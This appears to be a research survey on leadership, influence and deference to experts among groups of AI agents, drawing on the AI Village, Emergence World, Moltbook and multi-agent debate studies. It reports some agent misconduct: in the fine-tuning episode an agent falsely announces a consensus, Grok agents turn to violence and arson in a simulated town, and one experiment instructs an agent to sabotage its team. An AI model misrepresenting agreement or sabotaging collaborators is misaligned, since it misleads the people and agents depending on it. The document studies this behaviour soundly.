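### Why the results conflict

The table puts the main comparisons side by side, including Barkett's pair with equal titles.

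| Models | Task | More influential or resistant | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger and smaller models from one family | Agreeing on a meaningless label | Larger model | Won 67 to 83% of games (chance: 50%) |
| Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 2.5 32B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Agreeing on a meaningless label | None clearly | Won 25 to 39% of games (chance: 33%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B or GPT-4o against Claude 3 Haiku | Persuading other models | Llama and GPT-4o | About 30% more persuasive |
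| GPT-4o against Llama 3.3 70B | Resisting false answers | GPT-4o | Over 50% more resistant |
| One model with and without thinking mode | Keeping a right exam answer | With thinking mode | Gave way 7.8 to 29.7% less |
| GPT-4.1 nano against GPT-3.5 Turbo | Rating film reviews | Neither | Deferred in 75.7% and 77.9% of trials |
| Peers labelled as own family or "GPT" | Following a wrong majority | Own family | Followed in 16.4% and 6.9% of trials |

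Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different abilities. Llama 3.3 70B did well on a test of persuading and poorly on a test of resisting persuasion, and both results can be true. The difference between these abilities also explains why, in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, a stronger persuader had little effect while a stronger listener held out better. Ko and colleagues did find that larger opponents misled a fixed listener more, but often by only a few points, which is easy to miss when comparing models from different families.

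Influence also depends on the task. In the label game, no answer is wrong, so a larger model gains influence by being consistent. On an exam question, the listener may already know the answer, and the listener's confidence then matters more than who is arguing. A capability gap has its clearest effect in the label game, where models of similar size had nearly equal influence. A capability gap can't explain why Llama 3.3 70B was easier to persuade than a model with about an eighth as many parameters.

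Only the first comparison in the table includes closed models released in 2026, and its task has no right answers. A developer can test whether influence depends on the model in a particular group by swapping the models behind two agents while keeping the agents' names, prompts and speaking positions the same. If the more influential model stays more influential after the swap, the developer can then assign each model the wrong side in half of the trials to see whether it prevails only when it is right.

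## Finding leaders in long-running shared workspaces

Agents in a shared workspace choose what to work on, whom to ask and when to stop, and they often run for days. A leader there may decide which project the group takes up, or who does which part, even if it never wins an argument about a right answer. To find such a leader, an analyst has to use the log to compare what agents told each other to do with what they then did.

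### Reading a log for leadership

| Question | What to count | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Whose proposals does the group adopt? | Proposals that change the plan or the files | The group adopts nearly everything |
| Who assigns work? | Assignments that the named agent carries out | The agent had already planned to do it |
| Whom do others ask? | Requests for a decision | Requests for a password or a file |
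| Whose objections stop work? | Objections after which the group halts or changes course | A failed test would have stopped the work anyway |
| Does the pattern outlast the task? | The same counts on a new task | One agent still has tools that the others lack |

Many agents agree with everyone, so each count needs to be compared across agents. Kozobarich describes agents in the AI Village praising each other's ideas until, within five minutes, a scavenger hunt had become a worldwide network of time capsules with an analytics dashboard. The group took up everybody's proposals, so adoption alone couldn't have identified a leader. It is more useful to measure how much more often the group adopts one agent's proposals than anyone else's.

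The agent that writes the most messages is not always the leader. In June 2026, the Village's staff told a group of agents to follow a designated leader. *Fine-Tuned Leader*, a profile of that agent by AI Digest, which runs the Village, compares how much the agents wrote with how often they directed each other.

| Agent | Messages per hour | Requests made minus requests received, per hour |
|---|---|---|
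| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.7 | −0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.3 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.7 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.8 | −0.8 |
| Fine-Tuned Leader | 3.6 | +3.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.0 | −1.1 |

Four of the other five agents wrote more than the leader. The others carried out 99 percent of the leader's 111 requests, while the leader carried out 33 percent of the 12 requests it received. With only 12 requests, the 95 percent confidence interval for the leader's rate runs from about 10 to 65 percent, but even the top of that range is far below 99. These figures leave out how often the other agents carried out one another's requests. If they nearly always did, much of the 99 percent is ordinary helpfulness.

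The number of messages an agent receives is also an unreliable measure of leadership. *Silo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coordination among agents, counts an agent as an emergent leader if it receives more than 1.5 times the group's average number of messages. On the hardest tasks, groups with such an agent never succeeded, while groups without one succeeded 33.3 percent of the time. Emergent leaders may harm their groups, but a group that is already failing may also send more questions to one agent, in which case the failure causes the concentration of messages.

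Instructions to named teammates are better evidence of leadership. Of Wang and colleagues' 707 forum runs, 149 contained at least eight such instructions. In those runs, the most directive agent typically wrote about a third of them, so several agents usually shared the directing. Wang and colleagues also checked some announcements against the judge's record in two groundwater runs, where agents "claimed" the settings they planned to test next. Only 43 percent of these claims both named settings that nobody had tried and led to a test within two minutes. A third named settings that a teammate had tested minutes earlier. An analyst who relied on announced plans would have overestimated how well those teams coordinated.

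An agent can influence others without instructing them. Kozobarich reports that when one Village agent announced that it was finishing for the day, others tended to wind down too. AI Digest describes how Gemini 3.5 Flash, working under the designated leader, kept searching the chat history for new orders instead of finding useful work. We can tell from its searches which agent it was waiting for, even though it never asked anyone for orders.

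### An elected leader in the AI Village

The AI Village gives each agent its own computer, and the agents coordinate mainly through a shared chat. It began with four agents running for two hours a day and has grown to 27 agents running for eight hours a day. Staff set a goal, usually for one to three weeks, and then mostly let the agents work on their own.

In January 2026, the agents' goal was to elect a leader, who would choose the week's project. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!* reports that several agents proposed voting procedures at once, and that the planned ballot form never appeared. The agents voted in the chat instead, and each could approve several candidates. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied with nine approvals each. DeepSeek then won a runoff with seven votes, while one rival received one vote and the other received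 none. Only eight agents voted in the runoff, so most voters had probably approved all three candidates in the first round. The tie seems to reflect general agreeableness, and the agents showed a preference only when they had to choose one candidate.

DeepSeek picked an interactive fiction game, but how much it influenced the work after that is less clear. The game needed four rounds of repairs, several of which introduced new faults. Claude Opus 4.5 guided each repair through the checks, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the testing programs, and DeepSeek declared the game finished. On the second day, the agents' screens still displayed the instruction to elect a leader, but the group did not vote again that day because GPT-5.1, which held no office, ruled that the leader's term lasted a week.

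On the Friday the agents voted anyway and re-elected DeepSeek by nine votes to none, with the other candidate, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also voting for DeepSeek. DeepSeek now chose a knowledge base, and the group assembled 40 entries. The finished archive was on DeepSeek's computer, which the others could not access. DeepSeek could handle only text, so it could not upload the file. It tried to post the archive to the chat in 12 pieces, which other agents were waiting to decode, but the chat cut off the first one. The agents depended on DeepSeek at that point because it had the file, and they would have had to wait for any other agent that had it.

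DeepSeek therefore had real authority over the choice of project, while other agents directed much of the technical work. It may have kept some of that standing afterwards. AI Digest reports that in late May, DeepSeek coordinated a Village-wide rollout of its own documentation method in a room with no appointed leader, working entirely through other agents because its command line was broken. But DeepSeek may habitually organise others, in which case it would have done the same without having won an election.

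### A leader that the agents trained

In May 2026, the AI Village staff asked a few agents to create their own leader by fine-tuning a model, which means training an existing model further on examples. Nobody had authority over this project at first, so the opening days show how agents behave without a leader. The staff's account, *AIs finetune their own leader*, describes how Claude Opus 4.7 proposed training a very small model and drafted ten example scenarios while the others were still reading about the task. One scenario was about how a leader should avoid forcing a consensus. Gemini 3.5 Flash suggested a somewhat larger model, but Opus 4.7 ignored the suggestion and assumed that the silent GPT-5.5 agreed. Kimi K2.6 accepted after Opus 4.7 told it that the group had nearly reached a consensus.

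Opus 4.7 set the group's direction by starting early and announcing agreement it didn't have. That direction turned out to be bad. The small model eventually posted in the chat but could not use its other tools, and on the third day the staff told the agents to train Kimi K2.6 instead.

Two other agents influenced the project. GPT-5.5 objected that one version of the small model sometimes produced stray text. The group still chose that version, but at GPT-5.5's insistence it attached a note about the fault when it sent the model to the staff. Claude Opus 4.8 joined on the day of the switch to Kimi and found that the new model kept leaving blanks in its answers because the agents had been testing it without giving it the current goal. Adding one line raised its test score from 0.793 to 0.927. Opus 4.8 had no history in the group, and its influence came from a result the others could check.

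The agents trained the final leader on 22 distinct examples, which they obtained by telling Kimi K2.6 to act as the leader they wanted. A temporary version became leader at the end of that week. Its first project was a toolkit for agents that work together, and it named an owner for every part. The other agents had a working package by the end of the day.

For the next goal, "Follow your leader!", a permanent version of the model launched Village Pulse, a dashboard of the Village's activity. The model issued orders in timed rounds, often with the line "NO pausing. NO searching. NO standing by." In five days, the group merged 60 sets of changes and increased the number of automated tests from 41 to 392. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly paused despite the orders.

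The table separates what the staff decided from what the agents did on their own.

| Goal | Decided by staff | Decided by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Elect a leader | That there would be a leader, and that it would choose the project | The voting method, the winner, the length of the term and who ran the repairs |
| Fine-tune a leader | Who took part, and the switch to Kimi K2.6 | The leader's style, the training examples and who did the work |
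| Follow the leader | That the others should follow it, with the option of voting it out | The project, the constant rounds of work and never holding a vote |

The goal told the agents to follow the leader, so their obedience is weak evidence of whether they respected its judgement, though the staff found it striking that they praised it to the end and never tried to remove it. There is better evidence from the last day of that week, when the leader accidentally ran out of credits for about an hour. Its own memory file records that the others merged eight sets of changes in the meantime, so they didn't need its orders from minute to minute. But they spent the hour reviewing and testing the project it had given them, so we can't tell from the outage whether they would have chosen a new project without it.

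AI Digest's *Kimi K2.6* describes the Kimi K2.6 agent as the leader's most diligent follower, and the table of requests also shows that the other agents directed it more than they directed anyone else. The leader was a modified version of the same model, so the follower may have found its messages especially natural, but the Village has no trained leader built on another model for comparison.

### Roles that form without assignment

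Shorter conversations are easier to repeat than long-running workspaces. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) ran 208 of them under 12 sets of conditions. In the standard version, seven models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS 120B, planned a food-delivery app in a group chat. The prompt gave each agent only its own name and the others' names. Two language models labelled all 13,786 messages. A message counted as leading if it assigned a task to another agent by name.

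The agents differed significantly in how often they led, agreed and commented on the discussion. El Kandoussi measured how similar their mixes of behaviour were, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity was 0.56 for the seven different models and 0.85 for eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Mixed groups seem to divide into roles more readily, though copies of another model might differ more than the Llama copies did. When the prompt gave real model names instead of labels like "Agent-A", the average rose to 0.77. The agents also assigned fewer tasks to each other, and no model became dominant, so well-known names did not create a ranking here either.

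These results are better evidence about roles than about leadership. The labels record attempts to assign work, so a message that nobody acts on counts as much as one that the whole group follows. El Kandoussi also found that leading disappeared when each agent worked alone, but the count had to be zero because an agent on its own has nobody to assign a task to. The finding therefore doesn't support El Kandoussi's inference that leading emerges from interaction.

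The experiment also included an agent that returned only an error notice in every run. In the 21 standard runs, only 13 messages responded to this failure. Eight noted the agent's absence, in two the sender took over its work, and in three the sender gave the work to another agent. Agents can reorganise without instructions, but they rarely did in this setting.

Roles may also last no longer than a task. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) let agents choose their own roles and found that groups of eight used 5,006 different role names and reinvented their specialities for each task. The turnover was probably lower than the number of names suggests, because "data architect" and "database lead" may describe the same work. Even groups of 64 formed no more than two layers of management.

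A platform's design can also help create a hierarchy. In *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026), groups of 9 to 25 agents could follow each other and see a ranking, and they imitated some agents more than others. Some of that difference had already appeared in an earlier phase without a ranking, so the ranking can't be the whole cause. The sessions lasted about an hour, too short to tell whether the same agents would have kept their lead.

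### Votes and rules in Emergence World

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) observed agents for much longer in *Emergence World*, running five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. The prompts assigned roles such as "conflict mediator" and "innovation leader", so the roles did not form spontaneously. Agents could propose new rules, which passed if at least 70 percent of the votes were in favour.

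The towns developed very differently. The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and all ten survived. The Grok agents turned to violence and arson, and none were left after four days. The GPT-5-mini agents never voted and also died out.

The Claude town isn't a good place to look for a leader, despite its high turnout, because 98 percent of its votes were in favour. When nearly everything passes, the agent with the most successful proposals may just be the one that makes the most. The mixed town, where little more than half of the votes were in favour, would be more informative. Akkil and colleagues mainly report totals for each town, but they have released the votes and proposals, so other researchers could check whose proposals tended to pass.

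They would also need to check what happened after each vote. In the mixed town, the survivors approved a proposal to create a new agent called Lux. The system marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The proposal still influenced what the others worked on, since they spent several days on a welcome protocol and a letter to Lux.

Citations are also evidence of influence. On the twelfth day, an agent called Lovely published a statistical analysis of the town that cited four earlier papers by residents, including one by an agent called Kade. Lovely evidently drew on other agents' work, but Lovely and Kade both ran on Claude, so their shared interests may come as much from the model as from their influence on each other.

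Akkil and colleagues argue that the surrounding group changes how a model behaves. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 percent of their actions in a town of their own and 0.4 percent in a mixed town. The agents in the mixed town may have conformed to more peaceful neighbours, or they may have had fewer attacks to respond to. The mixed-town figure comes from three Grok agents in one reported run. The researchers ran each town several times and say that the general outcomes were consistent, though the numbers varied.

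### Whether influence lasts on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network on which agents post, comment and vote, has more than two million registered agents, so it offers far more chances for leaders to emerge. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that the top 10 percent of agents receive nearly half of all interactions. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) finds a similar skew in a measure that gives more weight to connections with well-connected agents, and concludes that an elite core drives what spreads on the platform.

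Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, reached the opposite conclusion by checking whether the same agents stayed on top. For each day, they built a network with links from each commenter to the agents it replied to. They scored the agents with PageRank, which gives an agent a high score if other high-scoring agents reply to it. They then ranked the agents by score, found the largest gap between consecutive scores, and called every agent above it a supernode.

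The important result is that the supernodes changed from day to day, which is compatible with the other two studies. If a different agent goes viral every day, attention is highly concentrated each day, but no agent becomes a lasting influencer. There were never more than nine supernodes, but that number means little because the largest gap in such a skewed ranking usually lies near the top.

Attention also doesn't prove influence, so Li and colleagues tested whether agents changed after an interaction. They measured how similar an agent's posts were to a particular post before and after the agent commented on it. Because two agents may write about the same news on the same day without influencing each other, they did the same with random posts from that day that the agent had not commented on. On average, commenting had no measurable effect, and the two sets of results largely overlapped.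 The test could still miss an agent that adopts a tool or follows an instruction without changing what it writes about.

Li and colleagues also published 45 posts asking agents to name influential accounts or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received valid recommendations, which conflicted. This is weaker evidence, since we cannot tell whom agents would have named in response to the 30 posts without comments.

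They attribute the lack of lasting influencers to the absence of a shared social memory. That would fit the contrast with the Village, where a few agents meet daily and keep notes on each other. But the two settings differ in almost every other way too. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that nobody controls who joins Moltbook, what prompts the agents have or which posts they see.

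### What a controlled repeat would need

The Village provides the richest examples of leadership among agents, but each happened only once, the line-up kept changing, and staff sometimes stepped in. Language models wrote the daily summaries and profiles, which carry a warning about inaccuracies and tend to focus on vivid episodes. Accounts can also conflict. The staff's article presents Village Pulse as the trained leader's first project, while the daily summary describes the toolkit before Village Pulse. Researchers can at least request the Village's data to check these accounts. A widely shared report that four idle chatbots formed a pecking order in two days is much weaker evidence, because it rests on one developer's post.

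A proper repeat would copy whole teams in the middle of their work:

1. Set up at least 20 teams of five agents, all copies of one model with the same tools and permissions. Assign names at random and do not mention a leader.
2. Define in advance what counts as an instruction, an objection and compliance. Have people check a sample of the labels without seeing the agents' names.
3. Let each team finish a task, and identify the agent whose instructions the others carried out most often.
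4. Make three copies of the team. Let the first keep its chat and memory files, and erase both in the second. In the third, exchange the leader's name with a teammate's throughout the records, so that the teammate appears to have led.
5. Give all three copies a different kind of task, and publish every log, including those of teams in which nobody led.

If leadership depended on chance alone, the same agent would lead both tasks in about four of the 20 teams, and the probability of this happening in eight or more would be about 3 percent. If the leader keeps its position only where the records survive, that position depends on the group's history. In the third copy, only the names on the earlier work changed, so if the teammate takes over there, the others are following a reputation.

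Repeating the experiment with mixed models would show whether some models tend to lead wherever they are. The copies with erased records would be the baseline, because a model that still leads there has a tendency to lead that doesn't depend on the records. Another set of teams should have a leader chosen by lottery. Comparing their compliance with that of the leaderless teams would measure the effect of appointing a leader, which can't be determined from the Village's election or its order to follow the leader.

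## Checking whether the group follows its most competent member

Swapping two agents' titles or models can show which of them a group follows, but not whether the group is right to follow it. The most competent agent can have too little influence in two ways. The group may adopt a less competent agent's answer because it lacks a reliable sign of competence. It may also give every agent about equal weight and so lose the expert's answer, which can happen even after someone has told the group which agent is the expert.

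### Which agents gained influence

Bause and colleagues also used the influence weights from their five-agent, five-round debates to look for traits that predict influence. The agents in each debate were copies of one model, but in most conditions their prompts gave them different roles (such as doctor or careless student), fields of expertise or writing styles. An agent counted as confident if it put most of its belief on one answer, right or wrong. Its competence was the belief it put on the correct answer.

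Confidence was the main predictor of influence, especially confidence relative to the other agents. An agent that is 70 percent sure may therefore lead a group of undecided peers but have little influence beside a peer that is 95 percent sure. Competence also predicted influence, though less clearly than stubbornness did, and the most stubborn agents gained the most influence. A statistical model using these and similar traits explained about 70 percent of the variation in influence and predicted with 90 percent accuracy whether a given agent would be its group's most influential. However, answering "no" for every agent in a group of five would already be right 80 percent of the time.

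Some of these links come partly from how the measures are defined. The formula for an agent's influence includes its stubbornness, so the two should rise together. Confidence and competence also overlap, since an agent can put 90 percent on the right answer only if it is confident. We therefore can't tell from the results whether the groups recognised competence or just followed confident agents, which tended to be the competent ones in these debates.

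Following the most competent member seems to have helped groups a little on the hard exam questions in MMLU-Pro. Bause and colleagues compared each group's final accuracy with a plain average of its members' starting beliefs. On MMLU-Pro, the debates did better in all 12 combinations of model and prompt style, by 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points. On common-sense questions, they did better in five combinations and worse in six. The comparison didn't include agents that reconsidered alone, so some of the MMLU-Pro gain may come from the extra rounds of thinking.

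### The cost of following the wrong agent

*Routing regret* is the loss a group suffers by giving weight to agents other than the best one for the question. Bause and colleagues calculate it from the *Brier loss*, which adds up the squared differences between an agent's probabilities and the truth. The truth is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, so a perfect forecast has a loss of 0 and complete certainty in a wrong answer has a loss of 2. The regret is

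Σⱼ πⱼ*r*ⱼ − minⱼ *r*ⱼ,

where πⱼ is agent *j*'s influence weight and *r*ⱼ is its expected loss given the beliefs that the agents hold.

Suppose five agents answer a question with four options. One agent puts 0.9 on the right answer and divides the rest equally among the other options, so its loss is 0.1² + 3 × 0.033², or about 0.013. The other four agents are uninformed and put 0.25 on every option, so each has a loss of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A group that gives all the weight to one of these four has a regret of about 0.74.

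With equal weights, the regret is 0.2 × 0.013 + 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.013, or about 0.59. The group's actual loss is smaller than this implies because averaging different beliefs cancels part of their errors. The average belief puts 0.38 on the right answer and about 0.207 on each of the others, so the loss is 0.62² + 3 × 0.207², or about 0.513.

Suppose the group instead gives all its weight to the agent that seems most confident, and picks an uninformed agent in a share δ of cases. Its expected loss is 0.013(1 − δ) + 0.75δ. This is below 0.513 as long as δ is less than (0.513 − 0.013)/(0.75 − 0.013), or about 68 percent. A random pick would choose an uninformed agent 80 percent of the time, so picking by confidence needs to be only slightly better than chance at finding an informed agent.

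The limit is much stricter if one of the four agents assigns a probability of 0.9 to a wrong answer and the group picks that agent by mistake.

| | Four uninformed agents | Three uninformed, one confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from following the competent agent | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Loss from the mistaken pick | 0.750 | 1.747 |
| Loss from averaging all five | 0.513 | 0.607 |
| Share of mistaken picks at which averaging becomes better | 68% | 34% |

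In the second case, two agents are equally confident, so a group that follows the most confident agent has to choose between them at random. It will be wrong half the time, well above the 34 percent limit, so one confidently wrong agent is enough to make averaging the better policy.

These limits concern the quality of the group's probabilities. If the group only has to name an answer, averaging does even better in the first case, because the right answer has the highest of the four probabilities, 0.38, and the group always names it. In the second case, the right answer and the wrong one tie, so averaging and following a randomly chosen confident agent are both right half the time.

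Averaging fails when the weaker agents share a mistake. If the other four each put 0.5 on the same wrong answer and 0.1 on the right one, the average puts about 0.41 on the wrong answer and 0.26 on the right one. This case is realistic because copies of one model often make the same mistakes. The group will be right only if it follows the dissenter.

Bause and colleagues also derive when a group beats its best single member. The group can gain in two ways, because different agents may be best on different questions and averaging may cancel some errors. Together these gains must exceed the routing regret. If one agent is best on every question, the group can gain only from averaging, so it has little reason to hold a discussion.

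### Picking the most confident agent on real questions

Some systems let the most confident agent speak next. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) checked whether this rule selects agents that are right. At each turn, every agent privately gave an answer and a confidence score. The table compares the most confident agent's answer with that of a randomly chosen agent.

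| Model | Questions | Most confident agent right | Random agent right |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Olympiad mathematics | 49.7% | 49.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Biology | 53.2% | 56.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Biology | 39.9% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Olympiad mathematics | 36.2% | 47.4% |

In the first row, the rule could make little difference because the group, three copies of gpt-oss-120b, offered both a right and a wrong answer at only about 1,200 of 11,100 turns. Even picking the right answer whenever one was offered would have reached only 54.9 percent, compared with 49.6 percent for a majority vote. In the last row, the rule noticeably hurt the results because Gemma's wrong answers in mathematics tended to have higher confidence than its right ones.

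Better calibration wouldn't make the group follow its most competent member. On the mathematics questions, gpt-oss-120b reported 79 percent confidence on average and was right 52 percent of the time. Jiang and colleagues almost removed this gap by rescaling the scores, but the rescaled scores were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling lowers every agent's confidence by the same formula, so it barely changes their order, and the group follows whoever ranks highest. Agents in a debate can also read each other's reasons, so they may choose better than they would by confidence alone.

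### Teams that average away their expert

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, studied teams that had a known expert. Each team had four agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini or both, two small models from 2024. The three tasks came from research on human teams. In two, the team ranks 15 items by usefulness after a crash on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. In the third, it ranks four candidates for student president.

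The experimenters made one agent an expert by giving it the official reasons behind the correct survival ranking, or all the hidden facts about the candidates. The agents stated their opinions, talked for four rounds and then gave final answers, which the experimenters combined by majority vote. In some runs, a message named the expert and told everyone to start from its complete ranking and avoid averaging. The table shows the ranking error, the total number of places by which the items are out of position.

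| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert unnamed | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Yacht | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Telling the agents which of them was the expert made almost no difference in the two survival tasks. Four agents that all had the expert's information did about as well as a single expert, so discussion alone did not lower performance. Results were worse only when informed and uninformed agents had to agree. Pappu and colleagues conclude that the teams' main problem was making use of the expert rather than identifying it.

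Pappu and colleagues also had a program search for a better message on the Moon task. It ended up with one telling agents that the safest strategy was to copy the expert's ranking exactly. This cut the error from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. The researchers emphasize the remaining gap and argue that phrasing isn't the bottleneck. But the new wording removed two-thirds of the gap, so phrasing evidently matters a good deal, though it has to be blunt enough to end most of the discussion.

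Unlike these teams, human teams in some earlier studies matched their best member once they knew who it was. But people don't always manage this, as the equality bias shows.

### Compromise instead of deference

To find out what went wrong, Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro label the turns in 30 conversations per task in which the team knew which member was the expert. A non-expert *deferred* if it adopted the expert's ranking because of the expert's knowledge. It *compromised* if it proposed a position between the expert's and its own. In one Moon conversation, the expert refused to move a heating unit up the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their spacesuits controlled temperature. Another agent agreed that these points were valid, then proposed eighth place as a compromise.

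Teams that compromised more fell further behind their expert, with a correlation of 0.55 on the Moon task and 0.69 on the student election. Teams that deferred more came closer to the expert (−0.44 and −0.68). Teams also did worse when their expert accommodated the others. The yacht task showed the same tendencies, but they were not statistically significant.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because a team that adopts the expert's whole ranking has no gap by definition, and a team that disagrees more has more chances both to compromise and to make errors. Still, averaging alone could produce errors of this kind. If an item belongs in 13th place, and the expert puts it there but three other agents put it in fifth, the average is seventh place, which is six places off.

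The same arithmetic may explain why larger teams did worse. With one non-expert, the average in this example is four places off, and with seven it is seven places off. Pappu and colleagues compared teams of two, four and eight agents and found that the gap between team and expert grew with team size in all three tasks, whether or not the team knew who the expert was. But every team had one expert, so the share of non-experts also grew with team size. The experiment can't show that a team of eight with four experts would do worse than a team of two with one.

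Averaging also limits how much harm one agent can do. In another test, Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible survival ranking and told it to sabotage the team. The team's ranking got only slightly worse. They suggest that the same tendency to compromise dilutes the influence of both experts and saboteurs. That is plausible, but the test had only three runs per condition, and none of these teams had an expert, so it doesn't show how one team would treat both.

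Much newer models still give way. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested flagship models including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on negotiations where the goal was the best combined result for both sides. Working alone with all the facts, the models always found the best split. With a cooperative teammate, they reached it in 84 percent of runs. When a scripted teammate pressed for its own, weaker split and threatened to leave, they reached the best split in only 14 percent of runs and accepted the teammate's split in 81 percent.

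In one negotiation, Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the best split, worth 39 points, and then accepted one worth 37. More reasoning did not help, as Opus gave way in 90 percent of runs at its default setting and 96 percent at high effort. Wu and colleagues tested bargaining rather than expertise, and accepting two fewer points may be better than losing the deal. But the models gave up a solution they had found themselves, much like the experts who accommodated their teams.

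### What the 6.3 to 41.1 percent gaps measure

Pappu and colleagues also tested mixed teams of four models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Team, expert unnamed | Team, expert named | Best single model | At least one member right |
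|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad exam) | 83.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 44.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 14.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 61.0 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

The paper's headline result is that teams fall 6.3 to 41.1 percent short of their expert. These figures compare the team with the last column, which is the score a team would get if it picked a correct member on every question where there is one. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the gap is (47.5 − 28)/47.5, or 41.1 percent, but no member scored 47.5. The ideal score also includes lucky guesses. If four agents guess independently on a question with four options, at least one will be right 68 percent of the time, and nobody could know which.

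Teams that didn't know which member was the expert scored 0.5 to 2 points below the best single model on four benchmarks. With 100 questions per benchmark, these differences could easily be due to chance. The team fell clearly short only on MATH-500, where it scored 10.5 points lower.

The paper's conclusion attributes the same range to teams that knew who the expert was, but it comes from teams that didn't. With the expert named, the gap to the ideal was 3.7 to 24.2 percent, and the teams beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, by 1.5 to 8 points. Developers are unlikely to repeat this, because the experimenters used the answer key to choose the expert separately for each question, naming a member with the right answer whenever there was one. A team that copied the named agent every time would have matched the ideal. The teams came close to the ideal on SimpleQA but made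 much less use of the hint on Humanity's Last Exam.

On that exam, however, discussion without any hint scored 28 percent, double the 14 percent from a plain vote. GPT-5 scored 29 percent alone and its three teammates 12.5 to 15 percent, so GPT-5 evidently had much more than a quarter of the influence. On MATH-500, the strongest member was GPT-4o mini, and discussion barely improved on the vote. Its teammates included Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored only 33.5 to 37.5 percent alone and may have been unable to recognise a correct solution.

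### Why the findings differ

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they use different baselines. Bause and colleagues mostly compare a group with an average of its members, and on hard exam questions the group did better. Pappu and colleagues' benchmark teams also beat their members' average score, on all five benchmarks. They look worse because the study compares them with an expert or an ideal.

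The answer format probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. On a multiple-choice question, an agent has to keep its answer or switch, because no option lies halfway between B and D. Ranking 15 items makes compromise easy because every agent can adjust its answer slightly. Naming the expert raised accuracy by 7 to 12 points on four of the benchmarks but made almost no difference to the 15-item rankings.

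Differences in model strength can't fully explain that contrast. The MATH-500 team gained 12 points when it knew which member was the expert, and it consisted of GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two even weaker models. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were also the models that ignored a named expert in the survival tasks. A direct test would use the same models and the same expert in two teams, with one building a survival ranking and the other choosing among four finished rankings.

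The task also determines which member a group should follow. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had three small models from different companies talk until they agreed. The groups counted disks in a jar, reviewed scientific papers, looked for sabotage by another agent and forecast World Cup results. On all four tasks, the agreed answer was more accurate than the average of the group's opening answers. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite alone did better than the mixed group at counting disks and forecasting, as did Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 at reviewing papers. Gemini was the least accurate at spotting sabotage, so choosing it as leader based on the disk test would have been a mistake for that task.

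Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tested groups of three copies on two tasks, and the groups gained nothing from talking. In Bause and colleagues' study, copies did gain slightly on MMLU-Pro, perhaps because exam answers, unlike guesses about disks, come with reasoning that others can check.

When a mixed group improves, the main cause may be one strong member. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) found in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* that an agent gained from debate when its peer was better at the task, and that the gain depended on both the size of that advantage and how readily the agent accepted the peer's answers. In all five settings they compared, the majority did no better than the best accuracy of its most influential member, although other members had right answers that this member lacked.

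Teams can do better than this if they work out solutions together. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), teams learned from earlier collaborations how to divide roles and share information. They averaged 66.7 percent across five mathematics and physics benchmarks, while their strongest member scored 48.8 percent alone and 58.7 percent with as much computation as the team. Picking a correct answer whenever at least one member had it would have scored only 59.0 percent, so the teams must have solved some problems that no member had solved independently.

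### Comparing a group with its members

A developer can look for both errors in a particular group with a few hundred questions from its normal work whose answers are known:

1. Ask every agent each question alone, and save its answer and the probability it gives to each option.
2. Use half of the questions to find the most accurate member.
3. On the other half, let the group discuss each question. Score its final answer, the answer that the chosen member gave alone, a plain average of the saved probabilities, and a majority vote on the saved answers.
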